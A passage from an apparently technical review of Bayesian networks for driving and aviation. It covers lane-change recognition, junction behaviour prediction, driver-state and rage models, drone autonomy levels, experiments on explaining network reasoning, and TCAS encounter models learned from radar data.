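Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The sooner the system detects another car cutting in, the more gently it can brake. *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks for Detection of Lane Change Maneuvers* (Kasper, Weidl and colleagues, 2012) describes a network that Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, developed with the University of Tübingen to recognise such lane changes.

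Each sensor reading in the network is a child of the true value and of the sensor's current noise level. The network uses the true values to compute the probability that a vehicle is about to cross a given lane marking. It considers the vehicle's distance from the marking and speed towards it, its path so far, and when the spaces around it will become free or occupied. The engineers gave these kinds of evidence equal weight so that the network would cope better if a sensor failed.

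A vehicle that is about to cross its right marking but not its left one is changing lanes to the right. If the evidence points to both markings, for example because of bad data, the network treats left, right and straight on as equally likely. Next, the network compares vehicles in pairs. Each vehicle can move left, right or straight on, and the second can be to the left of the first, to its right or in front, which gives 27 possible manoeuvres. The network is object-oriented, which means that engineers build a fragment of it once and reuse it. The same fragment serves every vehicle, and it serves both markings because a lane change to the left mirrors one to the right.

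The engineers ran the network in a test car for about twelve hours. Of 968 manoeuvres, it classified 812 correctly (84 percent), missed 114 and raised 42 false alarms. On average it recognised a manoeuvre 0.6 seconds before the car's cruise control did. If a car cuts in 30 km/h slower than the test car, the gap shrinks by 5 metres in that time. This is a useful margin, because braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, to match the other car's speed uses up about 12 metres of the gap.

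These error counts depend on how the test defined an error. During the drive, a small program checked whether the network's sequence of classifications made sense. If the network went from "following a car" to "that car is leaving the lane" and back to "following", the program counted a false alarm. If it went straight from "following" to an empty lane, the program counted a missed manoeuvre. A driver who started to move over and then changed their mind would produce a false alarm, even though the network had correctly detected the movement. The program would not count errors that left a plausible sequence.

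The lane-change curve in Kasper's network also shows how early anyone can recognise a lane change from sideways movement alone. If the lane is w metres wide and the driver's sideways acceleration never exceeds a, the manoeuvre takes at least

T = √(6w / a)

With a 3.5-metre lane and a lateral acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a lane change takes 4.6 seconds at any speed, and the car's centre crosses the marking after 2.3 seconds. After 1.2 seconds the car has moved only about 60 centimetres, which could still be ordinary drifting within the lane. A reliable warning much more than a second before the crossing therefore requires evidence other than the car's sideways movement.

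### Knowing why a driver would move

A reason to change lanes is also evidence that a driver will do so. In *Situation Awareness and Early Recognition of Traffic Maneuvers*, Weidl, Madsen and colleagues added how fast a vehicle is catching up with the one in front, which radar can measure up to 200 metres away, and whether the next lane has room. They also built a dynamic version that tracks these quantities from one time step to the next.

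The test set had 336 recorded highway sequences, 236 with a lane change and 100 without. A manoeuvre counted as recognised when its probability in the networks passed 65 percent, a threshold the engineers had set on other recordings. Lead time was the time from that moment until the middle of the car's front bumper crossed the lane marking.

The dynamic network had the longest lead, 6.72 seconds, in a scene where the 2012 network's lead was 0.84 seconds. But both networks averaged 1.11 seconds once the engineers had given them the same extra checks. The dynamic network was less accurate, missing 10 of the 236 lane changes and raising 19 false alarms, while the 2012 network missed 5 and raised 7. Some of the additional false alarms could come from the new evidence, because a driver who is catching up with a lorry has a reason to change lanes but may brake instead.

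One of the extra checks rules out a lane change across a solid lane marking. Another makes the network assume that a vehicle with no vehicle ahead of it will stay in its lane, which is wrong when a driver moves over to an exit or returns to the slow lane after overtaking. This rule also overrides evidence from sideways movement, so it works like a prior probability of zero for a lane change.

The network's test for room in the next lane would also need changing before a car could use it to make its own decisions. The test treats the gap in front as safe if either the relative speed or the time to collision looks safe, so it accepts a one-metre gap between two cars travelling at the same speed, which meet both conditions.

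### The price of an earlier warning

By 2018 the Daimler team had learned many of the probabilities from highway data instead of setting them by hand. Weidl (2018), in *Surrounding-aware, Early and Accurate Recognition of Maneuvers in Real Highway Traffic*, compared several versions on 350 recorded sequences, half of which contained a lane change. Lane changes are much less common in real traffic, so the last column of the table uses Weidl's figures to calculate the share of alarms that would be correct if one sequence in 20 contained a lane change and every error on the others were a false alarm.

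| Network | Lane changes recognised | Lane-keeping recognised | Average lead | Correct alarms at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 network | 96.1% | 98.3% | 0.77 s | 75% |
| 2012 network with optimised parameters | 98% | 100% | 1.05 s | 100% |
| Dynamic network with learned parameters | 98.9% | 100% | 1.13 s | 100% |
| Static network with regression | 99.4% | 96.2% | 1.40 s | 58% |
| Naive dynamic network | 99.4% | 55.2% | 2.13 s | 10% |

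Although the naive network has the longest lead, it would be useless in a car. It assumes that its inputs are independent once the manoeuvre is known, but a car's distance from the marking, its sideways speed and its time to crossing mostly describe the same movement. The network probably counts that movement several times and becomes confident too soon, like the network with two cameras behind one windscreen.

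Each of the two 100 percent scores comes from only about 175 sequences. Even with no errors in that many sequences, the true error rate could be as high as 1.7 percent, and at that rate a quarter of the alarms would be false.

Optimising the parameters of the 2012 network added 0.28 seconds to its lead, and the dynamic network's lead was only 0.08 seconds longer than the optimised network's. The lead also depended on the recordings. Apparently the same 2012 network had an average lead of 1.07 seconds on the earlier 336 sequences and 0.77 seconds on these 350.

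The team also drove with the networks on highways in Germany and Luxembourg, and a display in the car showed what the networks recognised. In one example Weidl gives from these drives, a car was catching up with a slower vehicle, and the network signalled a need to change lanes 6.12 seconds before the car crossed the marking. The evidence from sideways movement came only 0.6 seconds before the crossing. In another example, the network recognised a car cutting in 1.32 seconds before it crossed the marking, and the test car braked at the moment of crossing. That timing doesn't suggest that the network triggered the brakes. *Early and accurate recognition of highway traffic maneuvers considering real world application* (Weidl, Madsen and colleagues, 2018) presents the approach as a way of understanding traffic scenes. The networks recognise manoeuvres, and choosing a manoeuvre for the car would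 need a further stage.

### Fitting the network into a production car

The test car ran its software on a Linux computer with a fast desktop processor. Weidl, Madsen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Optimizing Bayesian Networks for Recognition of Driving Maneuvers* why the same software would not run on a production car's control unit. The network needed 5.9 megabytes of working memory and up to 3 milliseconds for each pair of vehicles. The control unit could give one application at most 250 kilobytes and 0.15 milliseconds, because several safety functions share a 20-millisecond cycle.

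The engineers saved memory by halving the number of states of some nodes and replacing some tables with formulas. They also split the network into fragments and solved them one at a time. Each fragment passes on its whole probability distribution instead of its most probable result, for the same reason as in the overtaking example. These changes cut the longest running time to 1.42 milliseconds, which was still more than nine times the limit.

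The dynamic network was slower, taking 4.1 milliseconds on the car's computer even after the engineers ran its fragments in parallel. Weidl and colleagues later came close to the limit, but on a dedicated Linux computer rather than a production control unit.

### Drivers who react to one another

Most of the Daimler evidence concerns one vehicle or a pair, but at a junction without traffic lights, a driver may have to respond to several vehicles whose plans are unclear. *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments* (Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues, 2018), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, represents the whole scene in one dynamic Bayesian network.

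For each vehicle, the network has hidden nodes for the route the driver will take, whether the driver means to go before or after each vehicle whose path crosses that route, and the current acceleration and turning. A digital map supplies the possible routes. The speed limit, the next bend, the vehicle in front and any vehicles with right of way each limit how hard the driver can reasonably accelerate. In the model, drivers accelerate almost as hard as the tightest of these limits allows.

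Schulz and colleagues let each driver's action depend on where the other vehicles are now, not on the other drivers' actions or intentions. If drivers' actions depended on each other at the same instant, the arrows would form a loop, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. The drivers still react to one another, but one time step (0.2 seconds) later.

Exact inference would be impractical, so the software uses a particle filter with 1,000 weighted guesses, each describing the entire scene. The probability of any combination of intentions is the share of the total weight held by the guesses that contain it. To predict, the software runs the model forward for each combination, producing a set of possible futures for the whole junction, each with a probability.

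In one recorded scene, a car approached a junction behind another car that had to give way, and both slowed down. A version of the model that used the map but ignored other vehicles inferred that the second car was slowing for a right turn, which has the tightest bend. When the car became slower than any turn required, none of the routes explained its speed, and the estimates jumped about at random. The full network kept the three routes about equally probable until the car in front had gone, which was correct because nothing in the second car's behaviour yet showed where it was going.

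Schulz and colleagues compared the models on five real scenes with a total of 15 vehicles, recorded on a test track and public roads at two crossroads, two T-junctions and a roundabout. The full network predicted positions better than both the map-only version and a simple method that assumes constant speed and turning. Its advantage over the map-only version was small, and the two performed about equally over the whole data set because vehicles seldom affected one another. Choosing scenes in which vehicles interact is reasonable, since those are the dangerous ones, but 15 vehicles are too few to give a reliable error rate.

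The software took about 0.3 seconds to compute each 0.2-second step for three vehicles with three routes each, so it could not keep up with real traffic, although the engineers had not optimised the code. The model also assumes that a driver with right of way ignores everyone who must give way, so it can't represent a driver who has priority but brakes because another car is pulling out. In 2019 Schulz and colleagues turned to learning the behaviour model from recorded urban driving instead of writing its rules by hand.

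They also suggested adding the autonomous car's own possible plans to the forward simulation, to see how other drivers would probably respond to each. The car could then use the predictor to make decisions. Recorded traffic could not show whether this worked, because the recorded drivers were responding to what the car actually did.

### What a driver intends and what the rules expect

In 2012 Stéphanie Lefèvre and colleagues proposed measuring risk at junctions by comparing what drivers seem to intend with what they should do under the traffic rules. They tested the idea in field experiments with passenger cars that exchanged information by radio.

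*Learning-enabled multi-modal motion prediction in urban environments* (2023) uses a Bayesian network. Each vehicle has one node for the expected manoeuvre, which depends on the traffic laws and the other vehicles, and another for the intended manoeuvre. Other nodes represent its route, its physical state and the measurements, which can come from the car's own sensors or by radio from other vehicles. A particle filter estimates all the hidden nodes together.

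Suppose a car approaches a give-way line, and the gap in the main-road traffic is too short with probability 0.9. If the gap is too short, 2 percent of drivers intend to go anyway. If it is long enough, 90 percent intend to go. The car is approaching at a speed 20 times as common among drivers who mean to go as among those who mean to stop. The probability that the driver should stop but means to go is

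0.9 × 0.02 × 20 / (0.9 × 0.02 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 3.05 = 0.12

The network gives a surprisingly low probability that a driver who approaches fast will break the right-of-way rules. Most such drivers have seen that the gap in the main-road traffic is long enough, so the high speed raises the network's probability of a long enough gap from 0.1 to 0.59. If the sensor data make it certain that the gap is too short, the probability of a violation at the same speed is 0.29. Measuring the main-road traffic precisely is therefore as important as watching the driver who should give way.

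This kind of network goes beyond predicting a path and gives a reason to warn or brake, but it doesn't determine what the car should do. With a result of 0.29, the right action depends on how harmful unnecessary braking would be, and the network would need the utility nodes of an influence diagram to account for that.

### The half-hour before a crash

Su (2026), in *Relationship analysis between traffic status, risky driving behaviors, and crash probability*, uses a dynamic Bayesian network on a larger scale. Su, who works at the Chinese navigation company AutoNavi, used its in-car navigation data from the 30 minutes before crashes. The data describe traffic and risky driving on the stretch of road where each crash happened and on the stretches before and after it. Crashes were more probable in two of the network's time slices, and also when traffic and driving changed on the stretch further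 ahead.

This study uses recorded data and concerns a stretch of road, not one vehicle's choice. Su proposes using such results for variable message signs, in-car warnings and speed control. Each of these uses requires comparing conditions before crashes with conditions on ordinary days. If a pattern appeared in 60 percent of the half-hours before a crash and in 5 percent of all others, and one half-hour in 100,000 on a given stretch ended in a crash, only about one alarm in 8,300 triggered by that pattern would precede a crash. That might justify a lower speed limit on a sign, but not making a car brake hard.

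### Advice to a driver

In 2010 Robin Schubert and colleagues at Chemnitz University of Technology described a system that recommends lane changes to the driver. Cameras and radar in their test car, Carai, detected the lanes and the surrounding vehicles, and a tracking filter estimated how those vehicles were moving. The recommendations came from a Bayesian network that used these uncertain estimates. In his 2012 paper, *Evaluating the Utility of Driving*, Schubert chooses a manoeuvre by comparing utilities, as in the braking example.

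Advice is harder to evaluate than a prediction. An engineer can count how often the driver followed the network's recommendations, but a cautious driver may ignore a safe recommendation and an impatient one may accept a bad one. Even a high rate of agreement would show only that the network tends to make the same choices as that driver. Prototype tests of this kind can show that the whole system, from sensors to recommendations, works on a real road. To show that the recommendations make driving safer, engineers would need to compare many drivers who receive the advice with a group who don't.

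### Diagnosing an aircraft's software

The best-known aircraft work of this kind deals with software faults rather than the choice of manoeuvres. Software now controls many airliners and drones completely, so a software fault can look like a flying problem, as when a nearly full file system makes an aircraft oscillate. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe how Schumann and others (2011) demonstrated this with deliberately flawed software, which held every control message in a single queue while the system logged it. A delay of even one time frame could start the oscillation.

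The network has nodes for the state of the file system, the length of the queue, delays, and oscillation of the aircraft. Suppose that, when an aircraft oscillates, the cause is over-correction by the pilot in 90 percent of cases and late messages in 10 percent. A long queue appears in 90 percent of the cases with late messages and 2 percent of the others. If the queue is long, the probability of late messages rises from 10 to 83 percent. The numbers and the calculation are the same as in the example of the camera and the pedestrian on a dry day.

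The diagnosis has to happen on board. A drone's radio link is too slow to send the full state of its software to the ground, and a crew facing dozens of warnings from different systems has no time to sort them out. The engineers therefore compiled the network into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. For the two-node example, the circuit computes

f = L × 0.1 × (Q × 0.9 + S × 0.1) + P × 0.9 × (Q × 0.02 + S × 0.98)

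L stands for late messages, P for pilot over-correction, Q for a long queue and S for a short one. Each variable starts at 1, and an observation sets the variables for the states it rules out to 0. Observing a long queue sets S to 0, and f becomes 0.108, the probability of the evidence. The part of f that depends on L is 0.09, and dividing it by 0.108 gives 0.83, the posterior probability of late messages. In a large network, one pass back through the circuit gives the corresponding figure for every state of every node.

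Compilation can take a long time, but engineers do it once, on the ground. In flight the circuit performs the same operations every time, so engineers know beforehand how long an answer will take. Treewidth is still a limit, because a network that is hard to solve generally compiles into a large circuit. Schumann and colleagues left open how to handle unmodelled failures and how to generate the networks automatically from design documents, source code and log files.

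In 2014 Johannes Geist, Kristin Rozier and Schumann put Bayesian diagnosis on a reprogrammable chip suitable for a drone and ran it on recorded data from flights of NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft. In one case their system would have diagnosed a fault that the usual methods had at first missed.

### Beyond simulation, but mostly not into decisions

The 2019 survey was wrong to state that testing had been confined to simulation. One of the works it reviewed used a network on a ground robot. That network monitored 17 quantities, including battery voltage, compass bearing and the state of each motor, with 70 sets of data for training and 30 for testing. Kasper's network had also spent twelve hours in real traffic seven years before the survey, which did not review it.

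Kasper's and Weidl's networks recognised manoeuvres while a test car drove. Schulz's network made predictions on recorded scenes, and Schumann's diagnosed faults. Schubert's network recommended manoeuvres to a driver, who could refuse them. None of these tests shows a Bayesian network choosing a manoeuvre that a car or aircraft then carried out by itself in traffic.

Recent work has made prediction faster. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) describes a method that tracks a moving target whose goal may change, continually adjusts its model to the target's behaviour, and samples many possible paths. It ran about 547 times a second on an experimental platform. Schulz's software ran about three steps a second, but on a harder problem, a junction with three cars. Like Su's study of crashes, the new method stops at prediction. Road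 or flight tests in which a network makes the decision still seem rare.

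## Experiments with drivers and drone operators

Before a vehicle hands control to a person, it needs to estimate whether that person can take it. Traffic recordings are little help because they show what drivers did but not how tired or overloaded they were. Researchers have therefore tested people in simulators, measured how they were coping or asked them, and fitted Bayesian networks to the results. Other experiments test whether people can follow a network's reasoning, which matters if a human has to approve or overrule its recommendation.

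### Choosing a level of autonomy for drones

In *Adjustable autonomy for UAV supervision applications through mental workload assessment techniques* (2017), Bazzano, Grimaldi and colleagues trained a network to choose how much a drone system does by itself while one person supervises several drones. At the "warning" level, the software alerts the operator, who then lands the drone, makes it hover or changes its path. At the "suggestion" level, the software lists feasible actions and the operator picks one. At the "autonomous" level, the software acts without the operator.

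The data came from eight students at the Politecnico di Torino, six men and two women aged 24 to 27. They monitored between one and six drones on a map of a simulated city. The software rated each drone as safe, in a warning state or in danger, based on its battery level, its distance from obstacles and the network coverage. The students ran each test twice, once with warnings and once with suggestions, for about four minutes each time. A mission failed if any drone crashed, and in the hardest test all six drones needed help.

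Bazzano and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The students filled it in for each action they took, and after each pair of trials they said which level of autonomy they preferred. Each action became one row of data. The researchers trained the network on 80 percent of the rows, and it predicted the preferred level for the rest with 83.44 percent accuracy.

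Accuracy here means agreement with what the students said they preferred. Nobody supervised drones while the network chose the level, so the experiment doesn't show whether its choices would prevent crashes. An overloaded operator might prefer to keep control when handing it over would be safer. The students also never tried the autonomous level, so anyone who preferred it was guessing what it would be like.

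The figure is also a weak measure of prediction. Like the lidar network's 75 percent, it needs comparison with the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. Because the students stated a preference once per test but took many actions, many rows share one answer. If the researchers split the rows at random, the training data contained near copies of the test rows. Training on seven students and testing on the eighth would be a harder and more useful check. Even if the network had worked for all eight, it could still fail for up to 31 percent of similar operators.

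In the network Bazzano and colleagues describe, the number of drones in each alert state affects workload, workload affects whether the mission succeeds, and success or failure affects the recommended level. Once the outcome is known, workload therefore adds no information about the level, and the network can recommend at most two of the three levels, one for each outcome. During a real mission the outcome isn't known yet, and an operator can't fill in a workload questionnaire in an emergency, so the network would have to work from the alert counts alone. If the test rows included the outcome, the network was tested on a different task.

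*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a way to estimate workload without a questionnaire. While the operator is busy, a Bayesian network combines four indicators, built from objective measurements, into a single estimate.

It is also uncertain whether more autonomy relieves an overloaded operator. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people rated an interface with preset movement commands as less work than direct remote control (9.7 against 11.9 on a 21-point scale). But in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), the median workload of people monitoring drones was 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two where the drones took more actions on their own and explained each one. More was also happening in those last two scenarios, which may have caused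 the extra work instead of the explanations.

### Mental load and fatigue at the wheel

BERTHA is a European project to build a probabilistic model of human drivers for use in automated vehicles. *Bayesian network approach to building an affective module* (Młynarczyk, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) covers the project's module on drivers' mental states and uses data from 17 people in a driving simulator, eight women and nine men aged 24 to 61. The drivers answered questionnaires about mental load and active fatigue (roughly, tiredness from effort rather than boredom) at the start and after each block of mental tasks. Sensors recorded their heartbeat and breathing.

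The two mental states are yes-or-no nodes without parents. Arrows run from both to the average heart rate, the variation between successive heartbeats, and the ratio of slow to fast changes in heart rhythm. These three are parents of the overall variation in heartbeat intervals, which is the parent of the breathing rate. Age, sex and body mass index also enter the formulas. Inference runs against the arrows, from the heart and breathing measurements to the mental states.

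For a 20-year-old woman with a body mass index of 22 who takes 20 breaths a minute, the network gives a probability of about 0.72 for mental load. The youngest participant was 24, so this example lies outside the age range of the data. Młynarczyk and colleagues also found that older drivers seemed less prone to load and fatigue, but with 17 participants, a few individuals could produce that pattern. They call the sample fairly small and ask for more data.

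Młynarczyk, Calvo and colleagues (2025) had published an earlier version under the same title, with 1,892 observations from 56 people. An algorithm chose the network's graph by balancing fit to the data against complexity. When a driver's heart rate was above 100 and breathing rate above 20, the network gave a probability of 0.94 for mental load, 0.78 for active fatigue, and exactly 0 for fatigue without load.

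The zero probably has more to do with the fitted formulas than with drivers. For tired drivers without mental load, the network predicts a heart rate of about 61 at a typical level of beat-to-beat variation, with a standard deviation of only 4.4, so a rate of 100 is almost nine standard deviations away. For drivers who are both tired and under mental load, the standard deviation is 26.8. The much narrower spread in the first group suggests that few observations fell into it.

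People's resting heart rates also differ widely, and neither version has a node for the individual driver's normal rate, so a calm person with a naturally fast pulse may look overloaded. The 2025 data have about 34 observations per person, so their 1,892 rows contain far less independent information than the same number of rows from different people would. Neither paper reports a test on drivers left out of the fitting.

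### Rage and a lowered brow

The other BERTHA study, *Predicting subjective rage and facial expressions in human driving*, involved 34 people, 18 men and 16 women. Each went through a calm scenario and one designed to provoke anger, and repeatedly reported their level of rage. The researchers also measured how strongly each person frowned, raised the upper eyelids, smiled and pressed the lips together. They averaged each person's measurements within each scenario, which left 68 records.

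In the network, the scenario is a parent of everything else, and rage is a parent of the four facial movements. All five quantities lie between 0 and 1. A bell curve would give some probability to impossible values such as −0.1, so the researchers used beta distributions, which stay within the limits and can lean to either side. For frowning, the average m follows

log(m / (1 − m)) = −0.91 + 0.41 (for a man) + 0.36 (in the provoking scenario) + 1.10 × rage

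For a woman in the provoking scenario, average frowning therefore rises from 0.37 with no rage to 0.63 at maximum rage. A man typically frowns as much as a woman whose rage is 0.37 higher, so the network must include the driver's sex to infer rage correctly from frowning. The estimate of 1.10 is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 1.95.

The provocation raised a typical woman's rage from about 0.07 to 0.72, and both ends of the effect's interval were far from zero. A laboratory can support this kind of result well because each person serves as their own comparison.

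Inferring rage from a face is harder. The researchers sorted the predicted expressions into three profiles. The profile with the strongest frowning had an average rage of 0.64, but the middle half of its predictions ranged from 0.38 to 0.95. The middle profile averaged 0.34, with the middle half of its predictions between 0 and 0.68. The averages differ clearly, but the ranges overlap so much that a single driver's face leaves a lot of doubt about the driver's rage.

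Raised eyelids predicted lower rage, and the researchers suggest the movement may reflect people containing their emotion. Their coefficients support a simpler explanation, that raised eyelids are evidence of the calm scenario, in which people were less angry. With the scenario held constant, rage had almost no effect on the eyelids (0.03, interval −0.32 to 0.36), while the provoking scenario lowered them. The link may not hold on a real road, where there is no such scenario, and the eyelids may have responded to something else in the simulation, such as how much there was to look at.

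The beta distribution covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, but at least about a quarter of the rage reports were 0. A separate state for "not angry at all" would describe such data better.

### From a driver's state to a handover

The driver's state is a hidden node, like a pedestrian's intention, and it can become a parent of the outcome in an influence diagram. Suppose an automated car is approaching roadworks that it can't handle. It can hand control to the driver or stop in a lay-by. A serious mistake costs 1,000, and the driver makes one with probability 0.001 when coping well and 0.02 when overloaded. Stopping costs 8. If q is the probability that the driver is overloaded, the expected cost of handing over is

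1,000 × ((1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.02) = 1 + 19q

The car should hand over if q is below 0.37. In the BERTHA example, q is 0.72 and the cost of handing over is 14.7, so the car should stop.

That 0.72 comes from a simulator in which the researchers set out to tax people's minds. Suppose the drivers there reported load half the time, whereas on this road only one driver in ten is overloaded. The driver's readings are then 2.6 times as common among overloaded drivers as among others, and the posterior on the road is

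0.1 × 2.6 / (0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9) = 0.22

Handing over control now has a loss of 5.3, and the car should do it. The same heartbeat and breathing readings lead to opposite decisions depending on the base rate, which can't be measured in a simulator. The rage network has the same weakness, since half its records come from a scenario meant to make people angry.

The probabilities of a mistake, 0.001 and 0.02, are invented too, and neither BERTHA study could replace them because their networks have no arrow from the driver's state to the driving. Młynarczyk and colleagues say that their model could be extended in this direction, and they propose a milder use for it, which is to suggest that the driver take a break. Someone who has been sitting in a self-driving car is also more likely to be bored or distracted than overloaded, and the module estimates neither.

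### Whether people can follow the reasoning

Díaz de León Torres and colleagues claim that a vehicle could justify its network's decisions. This is true for an engineer with time to inspect the tables, but experimental results for other people are mixed.

The most careful experiment, *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 124 people to four versions of an interface. One showed only the usual graph with probability bars. The others added a written explanation, colours and animations, or both. Participants answered questions about two small invented networks, one about a skin condition that a beach or a sunscreen might cause.

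People given any of the explanations did better on three kinds of question: how much an observation changed the result, along which paths, and how one observation altered the effect of another, as when rain and a pedestrian's intention are both possible explanations for a camera's report. The gains were large, between 0.21 and 0.51 marks on questions worth one mark each.

For these questions, however, participants could find the answers in the explanation. When they had to work out what a further observation would do, the explanations did not detectably help. There were only three such questions, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. A supervisor needs to make such predictions when the situation changes after the explanation appears. Most participants had little or no experience with Bayesian networks. Another 55 people had timed out, dropped out or failed the introductory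 test, so the public at large would probably do worse than the participants.

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, recruited 124 people and quizzed them after an introduction. 65 percent could pick out an example of a node, and 85 percent knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows. The researchers excluded some participants, including everyone who scored below four out of five on the quiz, and analysed the remaining 88. They saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one, and most agreed that the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust.

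The experiment by Babakov and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust. They asked different questions before and after the explanation, so there is no rating of trust without it to compare against, and participants didn't have to use the prediction. The participants' comments are more informative. Several were confused because the graph showed the probability of severe damage rising from 12.8 to 55.3 percent, while the text said that the evidence "weakly raises" it. The text described one path through the network, and the graph showed the combined effect of all of them.

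People sometimes find an explanation of a Bayesian network harder to follow than the network itself. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people a network about a murder case along with four published ways of explaining it. Eleven said that the plain network gave the most insight, and 13 could draw no conclusion from one of the explanations, a table with several levels of detail. The study measured only how well people thought they understood. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, found that users considered their written explanations more useful than those of an older method, but this doesn't show that the users made better judgements.

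Participants in the Nyberg experiment took a median of 54 minutes, while a driver may have only a few seconds. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed responses and reduced satisfaction. Explanations of a moving vehicle's decisions would therefore have to be very short, perhaps just "stopping because you seem overloaded", which can't show whether the network counted some evidence twice.

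More trust helps only when the recommendation is right. If an explanation increases people's trust in good and bad recommendations equally, they will overrule the bad ones less often. A better experiment would give some participants a faulty network, such as the one with two cameras and no node for reflections, and compare how many reject its advice with and without an explanation.

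## Radar records and aircraft collision avoidance

When a cockpit warning tells a pilot to climb, the pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to follow it. Experiments can only simulate that decision, but ground radars in the United States have recorded tens of thousands of real ones. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, learned Bayesian networks from radar records and used them to test collision-warning systems. Few Bayesian networks for vehicles have been learned from so much real data, although these don't make decisions in the cockpit.

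### Climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide and is the last safeguard when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest. According to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, fixed rules then trigger a warning if that time is short and the expected distance is small. The time limit ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude.

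The first warning, a traffic alert, prepares the crew and helps them find the other aircraft by eye. The second, a resolution advisory, calls for a vertical manoeuvre, typically a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate their advisories so that the pilots don't both climb. TCAS doesn't move the controls. Its designers assumed that the pilot would react after five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of g.

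A collision avoidance system can fail if the pilot reacts more slowly than expected. With 15 seconds to go, a pilot in level flight who reacts as expected climbs about 210 feet, while one who takes ten seconds to react climbs about 85 feet. Safety evaluators count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the second pilot's climb might not be enough.

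Pilots also have reasons to ignore resolution advisories. Londner and Moss's *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018) cites a US radar study in which 51 percent of advisories came when the aircraft were safely 500 feet apart in altitude, and another 12 percent came during approaches to parallel runways. US crews are supposed to follow every advisory unless they think it would endanger the flight or they have the other aircraft in sight. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar calls TCAS safe but "very rigid" and says it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together.

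### Drawing an encounter from a network

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to test a warning system by waiting for them, and test flights cover only a few situations. Engineers therefore simulate millions of encounters with and without the system. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009), in *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*, describe the earlier models behind the TCAS mandates. The first, from the 1980s, covered only vertical motion. Later ones added horizontal motion but allowed an aircraft only one manoeuvre in each direction, so a simulated aircraft could level off but not climb again afterwards. These models also used far fewer encounters than the roughly 427,000 that the Lincoln engineers collected from 134 radar sites.

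*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the engineers' main model. It covers pairs of aircraft with transponders, at least one in contact with air traffic control. The radar data covered nine months and about 24 million flight hours. The engineers used a filter that imitated the TCAS rules to pick out close encounters, and removed formation flights and parallel approaches.

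Sixteen variables describe an encounter. Two give the vertical and horizontal distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Four give the airspace class, the altitude layer, the angle at which the aircraft approach each other and the bearing from one to the other. The remaining ten give the category, speed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate of each aircraft. One Bayesian network relates all sixteen variables at the start, and a dynamic Bayesian network describes how the turn and vertical rates change from one second to the next.

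To create an encounter, a program works along the arrows:

1. It draws an altitude layer, such as 3,000 to 10,000 feet, according to how often encounters happened in each layer.
2. It draws an airspace class from the table row for that layer, and then the other variables, each from the row that matches its parents' values.
3. It draws new turn and vertical rates for every second of flight, given the current ones.
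4. It places the two aircraft so that, if nobody intervenes, they reach the closest point that it has drawn.

The network's arrows prevent the program from combining values that don't occur together. If it drew turn rates and climb rates independently, many of its aircraft would turn and climb steeply at the same time, which real aircraft seldom do. A typical encounter lasts 50 seconds, including 40 before the aircraft are closest to each other. The engineers simulate each encounter with and without TCAS.

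The engineers let an algorithm search for the arrows and compared candidate graphs by their Bayesian score, which measures how probable the radar data would be under each graph. Suppose radar shows ten climbing aircraft, of which four turn, and ten level ones, of which six turn. The question is whether turning needs an arrow from climbing. If every turning probability is equally plausible beforehand, the probability of one particular record with m aircraft that turn and n that don't is

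m! × n! / (m + n + 1)!

Without the arrow, all 20 aircraft share one table row, and the record has a probability of 1 in 3.9 million. With the arrow, each group has its own row, and the two probabilities multiply to 1 in 5.3 million. The graph without the arrow scores higher because the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. More data can justify adding the arrow. With 100 aircraft in each group, if 40 turn in one group and 60 in the other, the graph with the arrow scores about nine times higher.

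In a related model of aircraft that fly without help from air traffic controllers, the best-scoring graph needed 9,296 parameters. A graph with no arrows needed 16, and a fully connected one needed hundreds of thousands.

Once the graph is fixed, its tables can be filled by counting. For a row of the vertical-rate table, the engineers counted how often each vertical rate followed the current one in a given altitude layer and airspace class, then divided by the total. The laboratory published all the tables to support the development and certification of new systems. An evaluator can therefore check any row against radar records, restrict the simulation to one altitude layer, or replace one aircraft's path with a particular departure route.

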